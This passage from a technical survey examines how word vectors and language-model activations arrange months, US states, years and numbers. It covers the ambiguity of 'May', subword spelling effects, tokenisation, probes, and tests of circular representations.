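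Oomoto and colleagues' scores suggest that displacements of this size occur. If their vectors all had a length of 1, the score for "may" would imply an average cosine of roughly 0.64 with its four neighbours. None of those neighbours is a month, so its cosine with any other month can't be higher than that. That puts "may" at least 0.8 from the centre of the month group, while the other months are about 0.2 from it. This is a rough estimate for a different set of vectors, but it suggests that a single ambiguous word could hide an otherwise clear circle.

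Excluding May also means that the circle is evidence only about the other eleven months and can't be used to measure how far May has moved. The principal components of those eleven months contain no direction in which only May differs. If a researcher later projects May onto the plane of the circle, the plot shows only the part of its position that lies in that plane. May could appear in its proper place between April and June and still be far above or below them.

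Karkada and colleagues excluded only one word, "may", and kept "march" and "august", which are also ambiguous. Excluding data points that fit poorly can make a theory look better, but there is a good reason to exclude "may" regardless of the theory, because it is also a verb.

### Removing the verb from the text

Storan and colleagues kept May in the analysis and removed most uses of the verb instead. Their corpus, text8, writes numbers digit by digit, so that "May 17" becomes "may one seven". "May" occurs about six times as often there as the other months. They kept an occurrence if it met any of these conditions:

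- The next two words are both digits.
- The previous word is a digit.
- The word immediately before or after it is another month.

This left 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences, in line with the other months, whose counts range from roughly 2,800 to 3,650.

Storan and colleagues then compared the months' positions on the first four principal components, an annual pair and a twice-yearly pair, with the positions that the theory predicts. They rotated or reflected the prediction to fit each pair as closely as possible. The average cosine between a month's predicted and actual position was 0.90 with all uses of "may" and 0.96 after filtering.

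Shuffling the month labels 500 times gave a baseline average cosine of 0.35, and 95 per cent of the shuffles gave 0.53 or less. The baseline is above zero because the fitting step finds the best available rotation even for months in a random order. The cosines of 0.90 and 0.96 are both far above it, so the verb does not destroy the circle as a whole.

An average over twelve months can hide a large change in one of them. The average rose by 0.06, so the twelve cosines rose by about 0.72 in total. If May accounted for all of that, its cosine would have risen from 0.3 or less, about the level of the shuffled months, to nearly 1. The other months probably account for some of the gain, because a displaced May can tilt the components on which all twelve are plotted.

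This is more direct evidence of a cause than the neighbour test or the exclusion. Storan and colleagues changed only which occurrences of "may" they counted, and the months moved closer to the predicted shape. The improvement must therefore come from removing the discarded text, most of which uses the verb.

However, the filter itself could help to put May in the right place. Its third condition selects occurrences of "may" next to another month, and the analysis then measures how often "may" occurs near other months. In a phrase such as "april may and june", the adjacent month is a calendar neighbour. Adjacent words also have the greatest weight in the count, since Storan and colleagues use the same weighting as Karkada and colleagues. The filter also discards genuine uses of the month in phrases such as "in may the army", while the other eleven months keep all their occurrences.

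The second condition also lets in some verbs. Because text8 writes the digit 1 as "one", a sentence containing "one may argue" passes the filter. This error would reduce the improvement, while selecting for neighbouring months would increase it. Applying the same three conditions to every month would show how much of the gain comes from selection. Starting from text with its capitals intact would be a simpler alternative. Oomoto and colleagues acknowledge that more careful preprocessing might remove much of the ambiguity they detected.

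### Vectors built from letters

The models of "may" above have no information about spelling, so they can't show what a shared ending does. FastText can, because it builds a word's vector partly from its spelling, by adding up vectors for the short letter sequences in the word. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to help with rare words and with languages in which words take many forms.

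The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the procedure with the word "where". FastText marks the beginning and end of the word, giving "<where>". The three-character pieces are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>". *Comparative Analysis of Word Embeddings for Capturing Word Similarities* (2020) explains that the marks distinguish prefixes and suffixes from the same letters elsewhere in a word. FastText also uses pieces of four, five and six characters, and the whole word.

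With the marks included, "september" has nine three-character pieces and "december" has eight. They share four of these ("emb", "mbe", "ber" and "er>"). The word "october" has seven and shares only "ber" and "er>" with each of the others. The difference is larger when longer pieces are included. Then "september" (30 pieces) and "december" (26) share 10, while "october" (22) shares only 3 with either.

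| Pair | Months apart | Shared pieces of 3 to 6 characters |
|---|---|---|
| September and October | 1 | 3 |
| October and November | 1 | 3 |
| November and December | 1 | 10 |
| September and November | 2 | 10 |
| September and December | 3 | 10 |
| January and February | 1 | 6 |
| March and April | 1 | 0 |

If every piece starts with a random vector of the same length, as in an untrained model, the expected cosine between two words is approximately the number of pieces they share divided by the square root of the product of their piece counts. With each whole word counted as one more piece, this formula gives 0.35 for September and December and 0.12 for October and December. It gives zero for months that share no pieces.

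Training can reduce this resemblance or add to it. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) points out that because the whole word is always one of the pieces, the model still learns a separate vector for each word. That vector can offset the shared pieces if the words' contexts differ. In a variant described in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), the letter sequences contribute their average instead of their sum:

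$$v_w + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} x_n,$$

where $v_w$ is the word's own vector, $N$ is its set of letter sequences and $x_n$ is the vector for sequence $n$. Averaging prevents the contribution of the letters from growing simply because a word has more pieces.

These counts refine the earlier model of a shared ending, which gave all four "-ber" months the same extra vector. In fastText, shared spelling should draw September, November and December together more strongly than it draws them toward October. Calendar order, by contrast, should place October close to both September and November, its neighbors. If spelling has a strong influence, September and November should be unusually close for months two steps apart, and October should be displaced from the group. This pattern would be much easier to distinguish from a calendar effect than a general clustering of autumn months would be.

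Mean-centring would not completely remove the weekday ending either, because some weekdays share more of it than others. All seven names share the pieces "day", "ay>" and "day>", but Monday and Sunday also share "nday". Tuesday and Wednesday share "esday" and have ten pieces in common, the same number as September and December.

Ordinary words can again serve as a control. "Member" shares as many pieces with "december" as "september" does. If "member" were closer to "december" in fastText than in word2vec trained on the same text, the difference would roughly indicate how much the ending contributes. The same comparison for the months would show whether the letters have distorted the circle the months form.

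### Spelling and meaning in letter-based vectors

Users of fastText often want its vectors to reflect spelling. *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments* (2026) uses these vectors to find different written forms of the same word. It describes similarity between vectors as a mixture of related meaning, similar grammar and overlapping spelling. In *Khmer Word Search* (2021), a fastText model trained on about 30 million words returned misspellings and alternative spellings among the nearest neighbours of the Khmer word for "clothes".

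Such neighbours show that the vectors are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of spelling, because a misspelling has the same meaning as the correct form. The same is true of the example in *Probabilistic FastText for Multi-Sense Word Embeddings* (2018), where "abnormal" and "abnormality" both help train the piece "abnorm". Sharing information helps here because the words are related in meaning. "December" and "member" would be a better test, since they share letters but not meaning.

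Form and meaning are also correlated in language itself. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, Orzechowska and Baayen (2026) studied two datasets of several thousand Polish words each. Statistical classifiers could predict features of a word's initial consonants from its vector much more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. One explanation for the fastText results is that the vectors already contain information about the letters. Orzechowska and Baayen also report results for word2vec, which is trained without using the letters within words.

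Polish grammar provides another explanation. Prefixes such as "s-" and "z-" can mark an action as completed, and they also create consonant clusters at the start of a verb. A vector that reflects how a verb is used can therefore help predict its first sounds, even if the model has never processed individual letters.

The four months ending in "-ber" are consecutive, so if the month vectors formed a perfect circle in calendar order, a straight line could separate these four from the other eight. A classifier could therefore identify them without any information about spelling, and its success would not show that the vectors contain the ending.

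### A less orderly result from GloVe

Not all static vectors show a clear month circle. GloVe also learns vectors from co-occurrence, and one commonly used set was trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of news text. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses this set and gives its size as about 400,000 words with 300 dimensions. In an informal experiment from 2026, the months in these vectors formed only a loose arc and were largely out of calendar order. The components chosen for the plot accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Compass directions came closer to forming a circle.

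The fitting procedure makes this result hard to use as evidence about particular months. It fitted ellipses to pairs of components and selected the best match. It also repeatedly discarded points far from the curve, as long as at least 60 per cent remained. It could therefore discard up to four of the twelve months, enough to remove May or every month ending in "-ber", so a good fit would not show that these words were in their expected places. The poor order is more informative because it appeared even though the procedure tolerates outliers.

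One proposed explanation, possibly correct, is that 300 dimensions are too few for such a large vocabulary. But Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that seasonal patterns are among the strongest in the data, and a model with few dimensions should preserve the strongest patterns first. The news text or GloVe's training method could also explain the difference. Or May may have distorted the components, and repeating the analysis without it would test this.

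In the same experiment, the months formed a recognisable circle, mostly in the right order, in the activations of Gemma 2B, an earlier small Google model, when the prompt stated that the word was a month. Such a prompt also reduces May's distortion in Gemma 2 2B. Word counts can show a distortion's source in the text, but not how much of it will remain in a model that processes whole sentences.

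## Evidence from activations: states, years and dates split into shared tokens

Tokenisation has effects that don't appear in word counts. Names in the same family can differ in how many tokens they have and which ones they share, and in some families these differences affect a language model's activations more than meaning does.

### States with two-token names

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The location of the US state" followed by the name of each of the 48 contiguous states, and kept the activation at the last token. Their theory predicts that the leading principal components vary slowly across the map, because states that are close together co-occur more often. The strongest component was instead high for states with two tokens in their names, such as New York, West Virginia and North Dakota. Karkada and colleagues concluded that it reflected tokenisation and left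 it out of their maps. The later components did vary slowly across the country.

This can happen because the analysis reads the activation at each name's last token. For "Texas", that is the state's only token. For "New York", it is "York", whose activation starts from the stored vector for "York" and gets information about "New" only through attention. The analysis therefore compares activations at whole names with activations at the second halves of names. In two-token names, the last token is also one position later in the prompt and follows a word such as "New" or "North" instead of "state". Karkada and colleagues did not test which of these differences produces the component.

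The effect must be large to rank first. Ten of the 48 states have two-word names. If an extra vector $s$ distinguishes them from the rest, it contributes $\tfrac{10\times 38}{48}|s|^2 = 7.9|s|^2$ to the total variation after centring. A geographic component along which the states have a standard deviation of $g$ contributes $48g^2$. If the two directions are at right angles, $s$ can rank first only if its length is at least about $2.5g$.

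This component was easy to recognise because the ten states are scattered from New Hampshire to New Mexico. A smooth geographic pattern would not be high in New York, low in Pennsylvania and high again in West Virginia. A similar component for the "-ber" months would be harder to recognise because those months are consecutive.

Omitting the component does not remove every effect of tokenisation. "North Dakota" and "South Dakota" end in the same token, as do "North Carolina" and "South Carolina", and "Virginia" and "West Virginia". The shared token should make the representations in each pair more alike. But the states in each pair are also neighbours, so geography should make their representations similar too.

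*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a multi-token word instead of reading only the last one. For the states, averaging would create a different problem, because the activation at "New" depends only on the text up to that point, which is the same for New York, New Jersey, New Mexico and New Hampshire. Half of each average would therefore be identical.

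### Years that share digits

Gemma 2 2B has a separate token for each digit, so the last token of the prompt "In the year 1935" is "5". The activation is read at this token, which has the same stored vector in every year ending in 5. Karkada and colleagues found that years sharing their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. This similarity appears in the Gram matrix as bright lines parallel to the diagonal.

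The lines are easy to identify as an effect of spelling because they don't follow the order of time. By meaning, 1835 should be much closer to 1834 than to 1735. The lines still preserve translation symmetry, where similarity depends only on the interval, because any two years a century apart share their last two digits. Checking for that symmetry alone would therefore miss the problem, which shows up as similarity rising again at certain intervals when it should keep fading. The "-ber" ending does break the symmetry, because it makes some pairs of months closer than other pairs at the same interval.

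Averaging over the digits would make the effect harder to notice. The prompts for 1935 and 1936 are identical up to the last digit, so their averages would share three of four activations, while those for 1939 and 1940 would share only two. Years in the same decade would therefore cluster because of their tokens, and the result would look like a timeline with a jump at the start of each decade.

### Numbers as strings and as quantities

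Spelling can also matter when each name is a single token. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models treat a number such as 911 as a string of digits or as a quantity. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on the whole numbers from 0 to 999. They report that each of these numbers is one token in all six models. No two of the numbers share a token, so any resemblance based on digits must come from what the models have learned about them.

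Their method is the main statistical control for spelling, and it has four steps.

1. **Build a table of pairwise similarities.** Marjieh and colleagues asked each model to rate how similar two numbers are, from 0 to 1. They did this for every pair in both orders and averaged the two ratings. A researcher with access to activations could use a Gram matrix instead.
2. **Measure the spelling distance for every pair.** They used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200.
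3. **Measure the conceptual distance for every pair.** They used $1-\exp(-|\log x-\log y|)$, with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. Apart from that constant, this is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. It reflects the finding that people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.
4. **Regress the similarities on both distances.** After converting the distances into similarities $s^{\text{spell}}$ and $s^{\text{quant}}$ and standardising the values, they fitted

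$$s_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, s^{\text{spell}}_{ij} + \gamma\, s^{\text{quant}}_{ij}.$$

They then repeated the fit with each distance alone and compared the shares of variance explained ($R^2$).

Spelling distance and conceptual distance can rank the same pairs in opposite order. For example, 785 is one substitution from 685 and two from 791, but its conceptual distance is 0.13 from 685 and less than 0.01 from 791.

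Marjieh and colleagues ran the regression for a plain prompt and for prompts with each number written as `int(...)` or `str(...)`, programming notation for an integer and a string. The first three columns of figures are averages over the six models, and the last two are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Prompt | Both distances | Quantity alone | Spelling alone | Added by spelling | Overlap |
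|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| Integer | 0.722 | 0.646 | 0.157 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| String | 0.621 | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.100 |

With the plain prompt, adding spelling to quantity raises the explained share from 0.608 to 0.726, so only spelling can account for 0.118. Either distance could account for the overlap of 0.096. Labelling the numbers as integers reduces spelling's contribution but does not eliminate it.

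The result depends on the choice of conceptual distance. When Marjieh and colleagues used the plain difference between the numbers, the two distances together explained only 0.567. If the conceptual distance fits poorly, structure that comes from meaning may be attributed to spelling. The spelling distance can also overlap with meaning. For example, 100 and 200 differ by one digit, but they are also both round numbers and presumably occur in similar contexts.

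The ratings are also outputs, so they give only indirect evidence about activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on the activation at the colon that ends the prompt, one to predict the quantity distance between the two numbers and the other to predict their spelling distance. The quantity probe's output had a correlation of 0.917 with quantity distance and 0.393 with spelling distance. The true distances have a correlation of only 0.266, so if the probe's output were its target plus unrelated error, its correlation with spelling distance would be about $0.917\times0.266=0.24$. The excess suggests that spelling also affects the quantity probe's output. The corresponding excess is larger for the spelling probe, whose output had a correlation of 0.650 with spelling distance and 0.527 with quantity distance. These activations come after both numbers, so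 they reflect the comparison between the numbers, not the stored position of either one.

The bias also affected the models' answers. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target. For a target of 785, for example, the choices could be 685, which has more digits in common with the target, and 791, which is closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the similarly spelled number in 37 per cent of the three-digit questions, while GPT-4o did so in 0.02 per cent.

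### The same regression for months

Applying this method to the months would require a different measure of spelling distance. Almost all the numbers up to 999 have three digits, but month names have between three and nine letters, and changing one short word into another takes few edits. "May" and "July" share only a "y", but they are three edits apart, the same as "November" and "December", which share "ember". An indicator for a shared ending, or a count of shared letter sequences, would be more suitable.

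Even with a better measure, the correlation between spelling and calendar order would remain a problem. The "-ber" pattern has a 0.84 correlation with the annual wave, so the regression would show a large overlap that it can't divide between the two causes.

The part that spelling adds would also be hard to interpret. Only six of the 66 pairs of months share "-ber", and the months in each of those pairs are at most three months apart. The regression would estimate the effect of the ending by comparing these pairs with others at the same intervals, so the estimate would include anything else that makes the autumn months similar. Such influences probably exist, since the autumn months also cluster in Oomoto and colleagues' word2vec vectors, which don't depend on letters. Running the regression on word2vec vectors first would provide a baseline. Only a larger spelling effect in the language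 model would suggest that the letters themselves matter.

### Dates in five languages

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether tokenisation or the internal representation of time better predicts how well models reason about dates. They selected 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote each question in each language in four date formats, some using the Islamic Hijri or Chinese lunar calendar, which gave 15,000 questions.

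Their measure of tokenisation is a fragmentation score, which compares a tokeniser's output with a sensible division into day, month, year and separators:

$$F = 0.2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{split}} + 0.2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{delimiter}} + 0.1\,\Delta N + 0.5\,\theta.$$

The first term applies when the tokeniser splits a unit such as "2034", and the second applies when it loses a separator. $\Delta N$ is the number of extra tokens, and $\theta$ measures how far the tokens differ from the sensible division. Bhatia and colleagues fitted the weights to human ratings of how serious the fragmentation was.

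To measure how the models represent time, they trained linear probes to read the year, month or day from activations, and called the probes' $R^2$ "temporal linearity". The table shows how each measure correlates with accuracy, on date arithmetic for fragmentation and on all three tasks for linearity. The second column shows the amount of text in each language in a large web collection.

| Language | Web text | Fragmentation and accuracy | Linearity and accuracy |
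|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| German | 66 GB | weak | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | weak | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models found a similar pattern. In Arabic and Hausa, which Bhatia and colleagues classed as low-resource languages, fragmentation predicted lower accuracy (coefficient −0.126). In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient for fragmentation was only 0.009, while linearity predicted higher accuracy (0.087). Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models see fragmented dates often enough in high-resource languages to learn how to put them back together. They stress that the evidence is correlational and that two languages are too few to represent all low-resource ones.

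The fragmentation score is a poor guide to how month names are split. The tokeniser of Gemma 3, a later Google model, keeps English "October" and German "Oktober" whole but cuts Hausa "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba". Yet "10 October 2034" scores 0.75, almost as high as the Hausa date at 0.78, mainly because of its digits and format. Across ordinary Gregorian dates, the same tokeniser's fragmentation score is higher in English (0.44) than in Hausa (0.33). Fragmentation therefore can't explain why most models do worse in Hausa than in English, even if it predicts accuracy within Hausa.

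Linearity is also a better measure for years than for months. If the months formed only a perfect annual circle, the best linear readout of the month's number would have an $R^2$ of 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but eleven apart as numbers. A well-organised circle could therefore get a low score. This may be one reason Bhatia and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent relationship between linearity and accuracy for months than for years.

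### Comparing candidate shapes

A circle should be tested as a circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this. The researcher proposes a shape by specifying how far apart every two labels should be. For dates, the label $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. With $\delta = |y_i-y_j|$, the ideal distance is $\delta$ on a line and

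$$d_{ij}=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

on a circle. For separate clusters it is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise.

The method then finds the linear projection $W$ whose projected activations $Wx_i$ best reproduce these distances. On activations that were not used to fit $W$, it calculates the stress,

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2},$$

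and the shape with the lowest stress fits best. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidate shapes in this way, using three-dimensional projections. Their date prompts described three people doing something on different dates, such as taking a bus on "the 16th of January", and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". In most of the models, the circle fitted the dates best. Several shapes often had similar scores, so they repeated the comparison on many subsets of the data and used significance tests to choose between them.

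They took activations at several positions, including the last token of the date and the last token of the prompt. Using the last token of the date assumes that it can represent the whole date. All the dates in January end in the same token, so information about the day must reach it through attention, and the shared token may make those dates' activations more similar. If a tokeniser splits the month, the last token is only a fragment, such as "oba" in Hausa. The main comparison of shapes avoids these problems by using the last token of the prompt, which is "was" for every date. Any difference between dates must have reached that position through attention, which rules out a direct effect of the month's stored vector, although attention could also carry information about spelling.

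Spelling could still have an effect even when the months fit a circle well. If "-ber" stretches the circle along one axis, a linear projection can shrink that axis again, and it can discard any direction at right angles to the circle. The method is therefore suited to finding a calendar in the activations, but it can hide distortion caused by the ending. Tiblias and colleagues did not include a candidate shape based on word endings, but one could be added.

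### Contrasts between languages

German links spelling to calendar order differently from English. Mean-centring can cancel the "-day" that all English weekdays share, but only six German weekdays end in "-tag". The exception is Wednesday, "Mittwoch" ("midweek"). If "-tag" adds a vector $s$, centring leaves $-\tfrac67 s$ for Mittwoch and $+\tfrac17 s$ for the others. Mittwoch should then be further from its neighbours than "Wednesday" is from Tuesday and Thursday in the same model. The two German names for Saturday, "Samstag" and the regional "Sonnabend", allow a closer comparison, because they mean the same day but only "Samstag" ends in "-tag". The German word for May, "Mai", is not a verb, so it can serve as a control for ambiguity. German can't separate the effect of "-ber" from that of autumn, though, because its last four months also end in "-ber".

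Chinese month names consist of a numeral and the character 月 ("month"), so January is 一月 ("one-month"). In the examples from Bhatia and colleagues, Gemma 3's tokeniser makes 月 a separate token. A last-token reading would therefore start from the same stored vector for all twelve months, and centring would remove what that vector adds equally to each. But the names for October, November and December also share 十 ("ten"), which September lacks. A spelling effect should therefore widen the gap between September and October in Chinese, but between August and September in English. This difference could help to distinguish a spelling effect from a general clustering of autumn months.

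Polish may offer an even better test. Five Polish months end in "-eń": January, April, August, September and December. They are spread across the year, so an annual wave accounts for only 6 per cent of their pattern, compared with 70 per cent for "-ber". If a model's activations for these five months were unusually similar, their positions in the calendar would be unlikely to explain it.

Comparisons between languages need some care because languages differ in how much training text they have and in how tokenisers split their words. A difference between "Mittwoch" and "Wednesday" would mean little if only one were a single token. Bhatia and colleagues had German and Chinese questions but did not compare "Mittwoch" with the other weekdays or Chinese month names with English ones. Karkada and colleagues and Tiblias and colleagues both found month or date circles in language models, but neither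 group isolated the effect of "-ber".

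## Experiments that keep the word and change its context

A more direct way to study an ambiguous word is to keep its token fixed and vary the surrounding text. The token's stored vector is the same in every condition, so any difference in the activations must come from the context. Comparing the activations layer by layer shows where in the model the meanings separate. For "May", this tests whether the distortion found in static vectors persists when a model processes whole sentences.

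### "May" alone and in a sentence

Karkada and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model with either the name of a month alone or "The month of the year is" followed by the name. When the name stood alone, "May" was off the circle at every layer. In the full sentence, the distortion faded over successive layers, and the arrangement of the months became increasingly circular.

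Gemma's tokeniser has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so the two conditions start from the same stored vector only if the bare prompt has a leading space. This doesn't affect the change within the sentence condition, where the token is the same at every layer.

Later layers might cause the fading by cancelling the part of the vector that comes from the verb, or by leaving it in place and adding so much calendar information that it makes little difference. If May's displacement stayed fixed while the circle's radius grew fourfold, a plot scaled to fit the circle would show the displacement at a quarter of its former size. Karkada and colleagues present the result as plots, without a measure of distance, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

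A simple measure would be each month's distance from the midpoint of its two neighbours:

$$D_i = \left\lVert w_i - \tfrac12\,(w_{i-1} + w_{i+1}) \right\rVert.$$

On a perfect circle of radius $r$, this distance is $0.13r$ for every month. If May moves half a radius out of the circle's plane, its distance rises to $0.52r$, and those of April and June rise to $0.28r$ because May is one of their neighbours. The other nine months stay at $0.13r$, which serves as a baseline. Dividing May's distance by this baseline would show how far May is out of place relative to the circle's size. The undivided distances would show whether the displacement itself had shrunk.

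### Why the cue has to come first

Attention can use only earlier text, and when "May" is the whole prompt, there is none except the start-of-text marker that many models add. Each layer's output therefore depends only on the token "May".

When two sentences open with "May", a left-to-right model computes identical activations at that word in every layer, even if the sentences use different meanings, as in "May is the fifth month of the year" and "May I come in?" The word "month" can affect only the activations at its own position and later. The model may still work out which meaning applies, but a researcher would have to look for that information at later words.

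This also suggests why the bare "May" stays off the circle in the last layers, where the model prepares its prediction of the next token. Either "I" or a number could plausibly follow "May" at the start of a text, but "I" is unlikely after "January". An activation that allows for both should differ from those of the other months.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that use context to determine an ambiguous word's meaning. Attention heads are separate attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. The study used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which a word before the noun determines its meaning. They left out the ambiguous verbs in their source, as in "broke the promise", because the cue comes after the verb and their Pythia models cannot use later text.

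In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head in the third layer gave the cue an average of 0.76 of its attention. Disabling the heads that Rivière and Trott had singled out made the model worse at separating the meanings. The heads in this model were sensitive to the cue's position, while some in a model with 410 million parameters still attended to the cue when it was further away, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere".

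Distance matters for the month prompt too, because "month" is five words before "May". Attention could collect the information from "month" itself or from "is", the word just before the name, where the model may already be predicting a month. Karkada and colleagues did not test which of these Gemma uses. Their theory covers static vectors and does not explain how context removes the distortion.

### What one template leaves open

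The phrase "The month of the year is" rules out the verb reading, but it also contains the words "month" and "year", so it could add calendar structure of its own. Mean-centring removes anything the phrase adds equally to all twelve months. However, a layer's effect depends on the month as well as the phrase, so the phrase could still strengthen the calendar component of every name.

The added context does not create the whole circle, since the other months already formed one, with the bare "May" out of place. The calendar questions that Engels and colleagues used, such as "Four months from January is", provide some evidence from a second wording, but they also put "months" before the name and have no matching condition without that cue.

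Other prompts would help separate the explanations. "She was born in" selects the month meaning without using the words "month" or "year". "The month of the year is table" would show whether the phrase moves any word towards the months, even one unrelated to them.

"The name of the girl is May" would be a particularly useful comparison. It keeps the capitalised token and the preceding "is", but makes May a person's name. In the original sentence, grammar helps rule out the verb, since an auxiliary verb rarely follows "is". A person's name and a month are both nouns, so grammar alone would not explain a difference between these two prompts. April and June are also common first names, so their representations should shift as May's does, while October's should not.

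### Two senses of the verb "may"

The verb "may" is also ambiguous. In "you may leave" it gives permission, which linguists call a root sense, and in "it may rain" it expresses a possibility, an epistemic sense. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether models separate these senses in "may" and "must". Their study shows how context and frequency interact in a closely related case, though it does not compare the verb with the month.

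They tested seven models: Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters (the largest), GPT-2, RoBERTa (which reads text in both directions), and four small models trained on child-directed speech or Wikipedia. For each occurrence of a verb, they summed its vectors from the last four layers. They averaged these sums over known examples of each sense. They then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the closer average, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time.

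The table gives the percentage of root and epistemic uses that the three larger models classified correctly. The sentences with context came from a controlled experiment in which 25 adults had confirmed the intended senses. The isolated sentences came from European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles.

| Model | "May" with context | "May" isolated | "Must" with context | "Must" isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
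| Pythia 6.9B | 90 / 100 | 27 / 99 | 93 / 93 | 98 / 19 |
| GPT-2 | 97 / 95 | 26 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 99 / 8 |
| RoBERTa | 100 / 100 | 95 / 99 | 93 / 95 | 95 / 87 |

With helpful context, all three models did well on both senses. In isolated sentences, Pythia and GPT-2 classified nearly every "may" as epistemic and nearly every "must" as root. These are the more common senses in general English. In corpus studies, 83 per cent of uses of "may" were epistemic and 84 per cent of uses of "must" were root. The isolated examples of "must" were mostly epistemic, so the models' classifications did not simply follow the majority sense in the test.

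Başar and colleagues conclude that larger models fall back on the frequent sense when context doesn't settle which sense is meant. The evidence is indirect, because they took the frequencies from published corpus studies and not from the models' training data. There was also an exception, as GPT-2 did better on the root sense when tested without context on 32 examples of "may" from conversations with children.

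RoBERTa's high scores on the isolated sentences suggest that Pythia is limited by reading only from left to right. In "there must be a lower back injury", most of the evidence for the epistemic sense comes after "must", where RoBERTa can use it and Pythia can't. The models also differ in other ways, but Başar and colleagues consider access to later words a likely reason for the gap.

They also removed parts of the context. In the controlled sentences, a sentence that set the scene came before an ending such as "the princess assures that the dwarfs may too". Removing the scene lowered Pythia's accuracy on "may" from 95 to 91 per cent. Keeping the scene but removing "the princess assures that" lowered it to 80 per cent.

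The nearby clause was therefore the more useful cue, but the epistemic versions used different verbs, such as "worries", and attention carries information about those verbs into the activation at "may". A classifier could partly be detecting "assures" or "worries" instead of the sense of "may". The surprisal results, which are higher when the model assigns "may" a lower probability in its context, have the same limitation. The month prompt avoids it because the text before the name is identical for all twelve months.

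The small models were mostly near chance on the controlled sentences, although the two small versions of GPT-2 reached 69 and 74 per cent on "may". A result for Gemma 2 2B may therefore not hold in a much smaller model. The tendency to fall back on the frequent sense is consistent with the behaviour of the bare "May", but the capitalised token has a different mix of uses, as a month, a name and the first word of a sentence, so the 83 per cent figure doesn't apply to it.

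### Other homonyms and regular sense changes

The month and the verb are different parts of speech, which should make them easier to separate. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared homonyms whose meanings share a part of speech with homonyms such as "fly", which can be a noun or a verb. They used ten sentences for each meaning and tested 21 models. Their score is the average similarity between uses with the same meaning minus the average similarity between uses with different meanings. It is measured in degrees and corrected for how similar random words are.

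At almost every layer with a reliable difference, the models separated a word's meanings better when they were different parts of speech than when they were the same one. In English, this advantage usually peaked at an earlier layer than the overall separation did. Grammar may therefore begin to separate the month from the verb before the model has used the rest of the context.

The layer with the best overall separation varied widely between models. It was layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a score of 16.9 degrees, but the last of 48 layers in the largest GPT-2. The highest score, 25.3 degrees, came from a bidirectional model with only 434 million parameters. Ma and colleagues note that architecture can matter more than size. Some of the bidirectional model's advantage presumably comes from its access to cues that follow the word.

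*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the same word's activations in two contexts across the layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the models' next-word predictions diverged most at the end. So a small distance between activations in a late layer does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the distinction between the two contexts.

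Some of Scott and colleagues' examples can't show whether context changes the activation at the ambiguous word, because the cue comes after it. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same activation there in both. "The bank of the river was muddy" has the same problem. Pairs such as "the grizzly bear" and "she couldn't bear" are better evidence, because the preceding words distinguish the meanings. The researchers also kept only pairs that produced different predictions. The size of the divergence therefore partly reflects their selection, but this doesn't explain why it peaks in the last layers.

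Many words change meaning in regular ways. For example, names of body parts often extend to parts of objects, as in "the leg of a table". *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models* (Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo, 2025) tested such patterns with 190 English sentences, including new uses such as "the knee of the chair". Words that people found less acceptable tended to have higher surprisal. The correlation between acceptability and surprisal was −0.78 in the best model and −0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B.

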